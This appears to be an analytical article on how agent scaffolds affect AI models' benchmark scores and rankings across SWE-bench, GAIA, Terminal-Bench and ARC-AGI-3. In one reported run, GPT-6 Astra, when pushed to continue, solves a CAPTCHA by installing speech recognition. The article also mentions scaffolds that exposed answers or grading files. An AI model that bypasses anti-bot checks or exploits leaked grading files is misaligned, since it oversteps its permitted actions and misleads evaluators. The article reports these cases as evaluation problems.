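The way a scaffold sends requests to the model can also lower the score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax measured a 23-point difference on the customer service benchmark TAU-bench between its own API and a widely used standard one. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. A scaffold built to work with every model may use the standard API and score lower as a result.

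Hidden faults can produce smaller gaps. Pi and OpenCode made agents run JavaScript with a different copy of Node from the one the grader used, and Dan and colleagues traced 13 failed runs to this mismatch. Thirteen failures hardly matter across the 5,778 runs they compared, but Kimi K3 had seven of them, and its largest gap was only 11 tasks.

A better scaffold can add little when a model already passes most of the tasks. GLM-5.3 passes about 96% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro, so even a perfect scaffold could add only about four points. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks from the 642. On these, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was one task for GLM-5.3, four for Kimi K3 and 11 for Inkling. Inkling's gap was nearly 22 points on the hard tasks, compared with 7.5 on the full benchmark.

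### A pre-registered test on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining facts, and each question has a short answer that a program can check. Starace used the 53 questions at Level 1 and the 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts per question.

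The experiment combined five models with three scaffolds:

- A simple loop, known as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- A three-role scaffold, in which the same model acts as a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that accepts the answer or sends it back.
- A plan-first scaffold, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

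These are the results at Level 2, leaving out runs that a software fault had ended:

| Model | Simple loop | Three roles | Plan first | Largest gap | Three roles against plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 10.9 |
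| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Starace predicted that at least one model would have a gap of at least ten points at Level 1, and Haiku's was about 23 to 25 points. The prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive was correct at Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap.

The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out the runs lost to the software fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the client software couldn't read, which ended 314 Claude runs, all in the three-role and plan-first scaffolds. Counting the lost runs as failures reduces Opus's gap to 14 points. If Opus had passed every lost run in the three-role scaffold, the gap would be about 31 points. Leaving the lost runs out assumes that Opus would have passed them about as often as the others. That may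 overestimate its pass rate, because the fault tended to occur after the software had removed earlier tool calls from the history. This happens in long runs, which are probably more common on hard questions.

The scaffolds also had different tools, although the plan had called for identical ones. All three had a shell and Python. The simple loop also had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Any score difference between the simple loop and the others could therefore come from the tools as well as the design. The simple loop made 22 tool calls per question at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two, and part of that difference may come from having to browse.

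The last column avoids this problem because it compares the three-role and plan-first scaffolds, which had the same tools. Opus's gap falls to 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Haiku's remains at 26 points, and Gemini's is 11. At Level 1, the same comparison gives 25 points for Haiku and less than three for every other model. So all the evidence that the strongest Claude model is the most sensitive comes from comparisons where the tools also differed.

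Starace had also planned to enable the models' reasoning mode but switched it off to control costs. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, so its advantage could be smaller with reasoning on. Most developers report benchmark scores with reasoning enabled, so these gaps are a poor guide to how much published scores would change with a different scaffold.

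The other two hypotheses had mixed results. The three-role scaffold beat the simple loop at Level 2 for the Claude models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was small enough to be due to chance. Planning first didn't help with questions that involved reading documents, though there were only 16 of these.

The scaffold and model also affected cost. Each correct answer at Level 2 cost $0.23 with Gemini in the plan-first scaffold and $1.20 with Sonnet in the three-role scaffold. Sonnet's figure includes money spent on runs that the fault later ended.

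### Are stronger models less sensitive?

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between scaffolds seems to have narrowed with each generation of models. These are the lowest and highest scores that Guo and colleagues list for five models:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Gap | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 | 30% |
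| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.7% (Anthropic's own) | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.7% (Anthropic's own) | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 80.9% (Anthropic's own) | 4.1 | 18% |

The last column shows the percentage of failures in the worst scaffold that disappear in the best one. For example, Opus 4.5 fails 23.2% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 19.1% in Anthropic's scaffold, a reduction of 18%. The gap in points falls by four fifths between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, but the percentage of failures removed falls much less. So much of the narrowing happens because stronger models have fewer failures left to remove.

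The spread of scores in the table also depends on which scaffolds it includes. Liu and colleagues found eight scaffolds that had run Claude Sonnet 4, with scores spanning 19.8 points rather than 7.8.

The controlled studies also show larger gaps between scaffolds for weaker models. In Zheng and colleagues' study, Qwen 3.6-flash had the lowest scores and by far the largest gap. Inkling was the weakest of the three models that Dan and colleagues ran, and it also had the largest gap. Epoch AI also says scaffolds matter especially for weaker models. At the top of the range, Liu and Han's two-point difference for Claude Opus 5.5 on Verified was not significant.

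Part of this pattern also arises because scores near 100% can't rise much further. Kimi K3 failed 26 of the 642 repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks in its worst scaffold and 15 in its best, a reduction of 42%. Inkling's failures fell from 102 to 54, a reduction of 47%. By this measure, the two models were about equally sensitive to the scaffold, although Kimi's figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few failures.

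Tests with more room for improvement still show large gaps for strong models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues compared public submissions for the same model:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex) | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 |
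| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 20.8 |

The three newer models are much stronger than GPT-5, but their gaps are about as large. Of the 20 models with at least three scaffolds, 14 had a gap of ten points or more. As with other public submissions, the teams may have used different prompts and budgets. Some of the best scaffolds may also score high because they were tuned on the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues note that in the original Meta-Harness work, the scaffold was improved and tested on the same tasks.

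On *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a set of difficult software tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 37.8% of the tasks in Claude Code and 29.7% in OpenCode. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding work beyond bug fixing, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored notably higher in their developers' own scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent. In their developers' scaffolds, the models searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much, which may help more on open-ended work than on small repairs.

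Stronger models seem better at coping with a bare or awkward scaffold. The clearest example of a weaker model failing to cope is Haiku, whose GAIA Level 1 score fell from 46% in the simple loop to 23% when it had to follow a plan it had written without tools. But a smaller gap between scaffolds on a nearly solved benchmark doesn't mean the scaffold no longer matters for the model. On OSWorld 2.0, where the best listed agent completes about 42% of tasks, a better scaffold could still plausibly add ten points or more.

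## Whether model rankings survive a change of scaffold

A change of scaffold can move every model's score a long way and still leave the models in the same order. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, some of which Zhang and colleagues cite, include a pair of models that kept their order and a pair that swapped:

| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist scaffold | Change in points |
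|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | −34 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | −48 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% | −34 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 34 points lower in the generalist scaffold, so Claude led GPT-5 by 22 points in both scaffolds. But o4-mini dropped 48 points, which turned its eight-point lead over GPT-5 into a six-point deficit. With only 50 tasks, that lead was four tasks and the deficit three, so the change in order could be due to chance.

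Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction effect

The model effect is how far a model's average score across scaffolds lies above or below the overall average, and the scaffold effect is how far a scaffold's average across models does. The interaction effect is what remains of a particular model-scaffold pair's score after subtracting the overall average and both of these effects. If a scaffold adds ten points to every model's score, the gaps between models stay the same. Only interaction effects can change the order of the models from one scaffold to another, though they may just widen or narrow a gap.

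Researchers can divide the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into model, scaffold and interaction parts in the same way. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, adds a fourth part for differences between repeated runs. Without enough repeated runs, the interaction part also includes random variation.

### The claim that scaffolds matter more than models

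In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that for models of similar strength on long tasks, the scaffold often affects scores as much as the model does, and sometimes much more. If they are right, some gains that leaderboards attribute to models came from scaffolds.

Some of their evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving to Claude Code. They also report that adding a search tool called WarpGrep reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which they take as a sign of interaction between model and scaffold. But the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models, and such a uniform gain can reorder two models only if they are almost tied or only one of them gets the tool. The reversal is a good reason to test both models in the same scaffold, but it isn't evidence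 of interaction.

Their main evidence is a controlled experiment in which they tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each model-scaffold pairing twice with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold summarises old steps, retries failed calls and returns clearer errors. The full scaffold also makes the model check each step, detects loops and can return to an earlier state.

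| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average | Variance across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% | 13.7 |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% | 18.5 |
| Variance across models | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 | – |

The variance across scaffolds averages 18.5 squared points and the variance across models averages 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Both figures include the interaction between scaffold and model. When the components are separated, the scaffold accounts for 16.7 squared points (88% of the total), the interaction for 1.8 (9%) and the model for 0.6 (3%).

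For example, GLM-5.1 is 0.1 points above the overall average and the full scaffold is 5.1 points above it, so their effects alone would give a score of about 63.2%. The actual score was 65.5%, so this pairing has an interaction effect of about 2.3 points.

The scaffold effect is convincing because every model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal one. But the ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models and scaffolds Zhang and colleagues chose. They picked three models within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, and designed the scaffolds to differ in how they handle memory, errors and checking. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every scaffold, the variance across models would have risen to about 77 and the ratio would have fallen to about 0.23.

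Because of the weaker fourth model, the ratio can't be applied to a leaderboard with both strong and weak models. That model wouldn't refute Zhang and colleagues, since they limit their thesis to comparable models.

The scaffolds may also have been worse than the ones most testers use. GPT-5.4 reached only 63.5% in the full scaffold, while the older GPT-5 scored 69.0% on all 500 tasks in Vals AI's tests. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues capped each reply at 4,096 tokens.

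### How many reversals chance would give

Zhang and colleagues count a reversal whenever two models swap ranks between two scaffolds. They compared three pairs of models across three pairs of scaffolds, and six of the nine comparisons were reversals.

Six reversals is the maximum possible, even though there are nine comparisons. Ignoring ties, two models can finish in only two orders, so at least two of the three scaffolds must rank any given pair the same way. Each of the three pairs of models can therefore produce at most two reversals.

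If the models were equally good and their order under each scaffold were random, there would be 4.5 reversals on average, and all six would occur 47% of the time. So the number of reversals is no evidence that particular models suit particular scaffolds.

Some of the reversals also depend on very small score differences. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold by half a percentage point, or one pass in 200 attempts. With two more passes in that scaffold, GPT-5.4 would have led Kimi in all three, and two of the six reversals would have disappeared.

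Repeating the run changed each pairing's total score by at most one task. The choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty. An interaction variance of 1.8 is about what chance would produce if any two pairings disagreed on only eight of the 100 tasks. Neighbouring agents on the public Verified leaderboard typically disagree on about 12 in every 100, so a different set of 100 tasks could easily have put these three models in a different order.

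### Five models in four scaffolds

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested a wider range of models on three benchmarks: 120 tasks from TUA-Bench (general terminal use), 99 from ALE-CLI (professional work) and 63 from Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks). On each benchmark, they ran five models in each of four scaffolds, plus Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, for a total of 66 configurations.

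All the scaffolds requested high reasoning effort and mostly kept their own default settings. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Vendor scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | – |
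| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | – |

Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by eight points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30 points in Pi, so which model ranked higher depended on the scaffold.

Claude's lead in OpenHands is only 36 tasks to 31, which could be chance with one counted run per task. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 38-point change in the gap, which would have a standard error of only about 12 points even if the four scores came from separate sets of tasks. That change is the most striking of many possible comparisons, so it is more likely to be exaggerated. But the gap also moved in GPT's favour between OpenHands and Pi on the other two benchmarks, by 11 points on TUA-Bench and eight on ALE-CLI. It therefore seems likely that the choice of scaffold affects the two models differently.

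The rest of the Terminal-Bench 4 ranking was stable. Kimi K3 came fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro fifth in all four scaffolds, and GPT always beat GLM-5.3. Only two of the ten pairs of models swapped places.

The same calculation for other sets of results, leaving out vendor scaffolds that ran only one model, shows how much the split depends on the models and tasks:

| Results | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance | Scaffold-to-model ratio | Reversals |
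|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 88% | 9% | 7.8 | 6 of 9 |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% | 0.96 | 18 of 60 |
| Li and colleagues, ALE-CLI | 33% | 36% | 31% | 1.05 | 16 of 60 |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.12 | 5 of 60 |
| Zheng and colleagues, bug fixing | 77% | 18% | 5% | 0.29 | 0 of 63 |

The ratio is the one Zhang and colleagues use, in which both variances include the interaction. Li and colleagues tested the same five models and four scaffolds on all three benchmarks, yet the model's share of the variance was 33% on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI and 88% on Terminal-Bench 4. The models' average scores span seven to nine points on the first two benchmarks but 47 points on Terminal-Bench 4, mainly because Kimi and DeepSeek did so badly there. Without those two models, the model's share on Terminal-Bench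 4 falls to 48% and the interaction's rises to 41%.

These results support the milder form of the thesis, that scaffold and model can matter about equally when the models are closely matched, but not a general rule that the scaffold matters several times as much.

### What went wrong in individual runs

The run logs may help explain why a scaffold can suit one model and not another. Li and colleagues examined 192 failure signals in matched runs in OpenHands and Pi, and found that the model started 180 of the responses. The scaffold contributed mainly by reporting failures to the model or leaving them unreported.

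Pi's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs on Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench ended in a command that never returned. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 sent GIMP a script without the command to quit, so GIMP waited for more input. In Pi, Kimi received no further output, and the run ended at the 40-minute limit. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause and passed the task in 11 minutes, partly because GIMP had already saved the image before it hung.

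GPT-6 Astra is less exposed to this fault because it sets its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in Pi. That could be one reason it does well in such a simple scaffold. Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to Pi is harder to explain from these logs.

OpenHands also lowers Kimi's scores by ending a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 48 scored above zero. In a payments task, Kimi finished its design and then sent the same malformed edit four times, so OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

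The scaffolds also differ when a reply reaches the length limit. Pi ends the run, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points, so a good pairing can carry over to new tasks. Part of openJiuwen's advantage may come from its setup, since Li and colleagues assembled the agent themselves from a framework and, on two of the benchmarks, configured it to show the model how much time was left. Errors from the model's provider, unrelated to tools or prompts, also contributed to Kimi's low score in Pi on Terminal-Bench 4 by cutting off replies in 25 of its 62 runs.

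The run with the higher score isn't always the one a user would want. In one shopping task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA in three scaffolds and each time asked the user to complete it. Two of the scaffolds ended the run there, and the model scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, twice sent an automatic message to continue working. The model then installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and passed the task.

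### Vendor scaffolds

A developer's own scaffold does not always give its model the highest score, even though the developer can train the model and design the scaffold together. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra, and trailed the leader by two to five points.

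On *PatentAgentBench* (2026), which tests patent work, five models from other companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had their highest average scores in Claude Code. Claude Opus did best in Hermes, and GLM-5.3 did best in OpenAI's Codex. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 13.2% in Claude Code and 15.1% in OpenClaw, a difference of about three tasks.

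Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 45 hard tasks. Each scaffold was best for two models, and two scaffolds tied for best on the seventh model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

The advantage that SWE Atlas found for vendor scaffolds was over the minimal mini-SWE-agent, so any fuller scaffold might have helped as much.

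### Evidence that rankings hold

The clearest evidence for stable rankings comes from Zheng and colleagues' comparison of seven scaffolds. In every scaffold, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat GLM 5.1, and GLM 5.1 beat Qwen 3.6-flash. The smallest gap between any two models in the same scaffold was 6.4 points.

Huang and Sun (2026), in *Does the Harness Matter?*, reach a similar conclusion from Agents' Last Exam. Changing the model in OpenClaw moved the score by up to 18.0 points, while changing the scaffold with the model fixed moved it by only five or six. A small scaffold they derived from OpenClaw reached about the same accuracy at 41% lower cost.

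Cheating may be one reason why public leaderboards can show larger scaffold effects. An audit found that some scaffolds had exposed answers or grading files to the model. In one case, replacing the affected runs with runs of the same model in a clean scaffold lowered the pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7%.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares nine models and four scaffolds on tasks from many benchmarks. The estimated effects span 45 points across models and nine across scaffolds. These estimates don't show that the ranking is stable, because the statistical model has no interaction term and so assumes that each scaffold helps every model equally. Comparing more models than scaffolds also tends to widen the models' span.

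On Terminal-Bench 2.0, by contrast, *How good is your harness?* finds that picking the best scaffold raises scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tested whether models and scaffolds have separate abilities that simply add up. They used a formula from educational testing:

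chance of passing = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A scaffold with more ability adds the same amount inside the brackets for every model, so it can't change the models' order. But an increase of 1 inside the brackets raises a 50% chance to 73% and a 90% chance only to 96%, so a scaffold can add more points to one model's score than to another's without suiting the first model any better.

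Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to results from some pairings of models and scaffolds, then used it to predict results for other pairings of the same models and scaffolds. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen pass a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified the figure was 0.930, close to the 0.949 from a version fitted to all the results.

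This is good evidence that most of the pattern is additive, but it doesn't rule out models with similar scores changing places in the ranking. A baseline that used only task difficulty already scored 0.852, so an interaction worth a few points would barely change the measure. Ge and colleagues also warn that the pattern may not last as companies train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

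*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether a benchmark can use fewer tasks and still rank agents in the same order. Ndzomga selected tasks of medium difficulty using agents in some scaffolds, then used those tasks to rank agents in an unseen scaffold. The order usually matched the full benchmark's, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. The paper reports stable rankings across eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, but this doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes, because the study compares the short and full tests within each scaffold. Claude could lead GPT in one scaffold and trail it in another, and the correlation could still be perfect.

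### Why more tasks may not help

A benchmark that ranks complete agents reliably may not reliably rank the models inside them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates the reliability of both rankings on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a scale where 1 means none of the differences come from measurement error, the estimates were 0.94 to 0.99 for agents but 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

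The difference comes from how the two claims treat interaction. If Claude does unusually well in OpenHands, that is useful information for someone choosing an agent. For someone ranking models in general, it is an error, and adding tasks in OpenHands only measures the error more precisely. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, reliability can't exceed this ceiling:

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of scaffolds)

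If the model and interaction variances are equal, the ceiling on reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. On Online Mind2Web, a test on live websites, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Doing so would not add more than 0.1 on any of the nine benchmarks.

In the same study, estimated agreement between two scaffolds on the order of models ranges from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.58. Low agreement can also mean that the models' scores are close together, even on a good benchmark.

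### When a ranking is likely to hold

The size of the gap between two models' scores seems to be the best guide to whether their ranking will survive a change of scaffold. Li and colleagues' results on three benchmarks allow 30 comparisons between two models, each repeated in four scaffolds. In 16 of them, the models' average scores across the scaffolds were less than six points apart, and 12 of these pairs swapped places in at least one scaffold. Of the 14 pairs with larger gaps, only Claude and GPT on Terminal-Bench 4 swapped. The six-point cutoff is drawn from these results, so it isn't a general threshold.

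Other experiments fit this pattern. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Kimi K3 led GLM-5.3 by one or two points in two scaffolds and trailed it slightly in the third, Pi, while the weaker Inkling came last in all three. In Starace's test on the harder GAIA questions, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each came first in a different scaffold, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was always fourth and Claude Haiku 4.5 always last. Differences in tools may have caused some of the changes in first place.

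A large lead is less reliable if the trailing model has trouble using the scaffold. If many of its runs end in hanging commands or malformed calls, a different scaffold could remove much of the gap. On Terminal-Bench 4, Kimi K3 was 30 points behind GLM-5.3 in OpenHands but only 13 points behind in openJiuwen.

By this standard, another scaffold could easily reorder the top seven models on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about 40 points lower and would almost certainly stay behind all of them in any scaffold that works properly with every model.

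## Which scaffold a test of a model should use

The right scaffold for a test depends on what the tester wants to learn. Someone comparing models wants the same conditions for all of them. Someone worried that a model could break into computer networks wants to know what it could do in the best scaffold anyone is likely to build. Someone choosing a product wants the model tested in the scaffold that comes with the product.

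| Question | Scaffold to use | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under equal conditions? | The same one, or the same several, for every model | The model did better than others in those scaffolds |
| What can the model do at its best? | The best one the tester can find or build for it | The model can do at least this well |
| How well does the product work? | The one its users get | The product works well on tasks like these |

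People often use a score from one row to answer a question from another row. Zhang and colleagues point out that readers treat the same published number as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress and a guide to which agent to deploy. Only the last use is well defined if the scaffold is unknown.

### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in one scaffold and 70.3% in another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, so it is not a pass rate.

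The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs the official tests, and its standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to two features of that scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. If the model had worked out that a certain button rotates a platform but hadn't noted it, it had to work it out again on the next move.

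OpenAI ran the public games in its own scaffold, which kept the model's private reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

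In September, ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of result. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, introduces a second scaffold, the provider adapter, which uses the memory features a company designed for its own model.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
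| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives the 97.7% score for Claude but doesn't name the scaffold. If 81.2% is the standard score, the scaffold behind the 97.7% must be the adapter.

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra under ARC Prize's equal conditions. With their own memory features, all four models come close to a perfect score, and the top two swap places. Neither column shows how well ChatGPT or Codex would play, because ARC Prize turns off extra tools such as code execution by default. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no such help.

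The scaffold also changes how much a model appears to gain from extra reasoning. In the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%, respectively. In the standard scaffold, it scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than at low effort, possibly because a model with no private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which the scaffold keeps.

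The *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, with no column for the scaffold. Someone who reads only that page could easily overestimate how fast models improved, because the gain looks like 92 points in two months. In the standard scaffold, the gain was 55 points.

### One fixed scaffold for every model

The argument for a locked scaffold is that if two models get the same tasks, tools, budget and scaffold, only the models and chance can explain a difference in their scores. Epoch AI adds that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. It thinks a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough to compare models, and Scale AI takes the same approach in its standard runs of SWE-bench Pro.

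But the same scaffold can suit one model and handicap another, because developers train models in particular scaffolds. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before each action, keeps that reasoning in the history, and summarises the history when it gets long. A scaffold that removes the reasoning from the history puts such a model in a situation it wasn't trained for. It would handicap a model much less if that model had learned to write everything important in its visible notes.

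*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a small-scale example of this kind of training. Frieder ran an open Qwen model in the Codex scaffold, recorded the exact tokens it produced, and used such records for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make successful behaviour more likely. All the training examples therefore presented tools and results the way Codex does. The system scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. The scores also reflect many other choices, so they don't show how much of the training's benefit would carry over to another scaffold.

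There is little direct evidence on that question. In the WebArena-Lite experiment on harness evolution, training could not make up for a web page that the scaffold no longer supplied. SWE Atlas found an advantage for vendor scaffolds, which could come from training in those scaffolds or from richer tools. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the standard scaffold but 0.1 higher with the adapter. That difference is mostly a ceiling effect, but a tester using only the adapter would have seen almost no progress.

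No scaffold is neutral, and a minimal one isn't automatically closer to neutral than a large one. This limits what a test with a locked scaffold can show, but the test is still useful. Zhang and colleagues, who are very critical of current leaderboards, accept a locked scaffold as valid if the tester discloses it and claims only that one model did better *in that scaffold*.

A poor fit between model and scaffold can also be a real weakness in the model, because plenty of software calls models through generic interfaces, where a model that needs its maker's memory features will do worse. ARC Prize defends its standard scaffold by arguing that it gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage its own notes. Testing that ability is reasonable, as long as nobody mistakes poor note-taking for an inability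 to work out a game's rules.

The provider adapter is a compromise between a locked scaffold and a vendor scaffold. Every model gets the same games and actions, and only the handling of memory differs. This removes one known handicap, but a higher score may be due to a better summariser rather than a better model.

### The developer's own scaffold

Most people who use Claude or GPT for coding do so through a product such as Claude Code or Codex. If a test is supposed to show how well a model will work for them, it should use that product. Epoch AI recommends leading products for measuring the frontier of what agents can do, though it warns that using them makes results harder to reproduce.

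The scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, but 72% to 75% in the scaffold built by its developer, xAI. A customer considering xAI's own coding agent would have learned little from the lower figure.

It is much harder to say where such a gain came from. OpenAI updated Codex when it released GPT-6 Astra. It reports that the new model and scaffold together complete tasks on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the existing product. Users don't need to know how much of the speedup came from each part, but someone estimating how quickly models are improving does, and would have to run the old model in the new Codex to find out.

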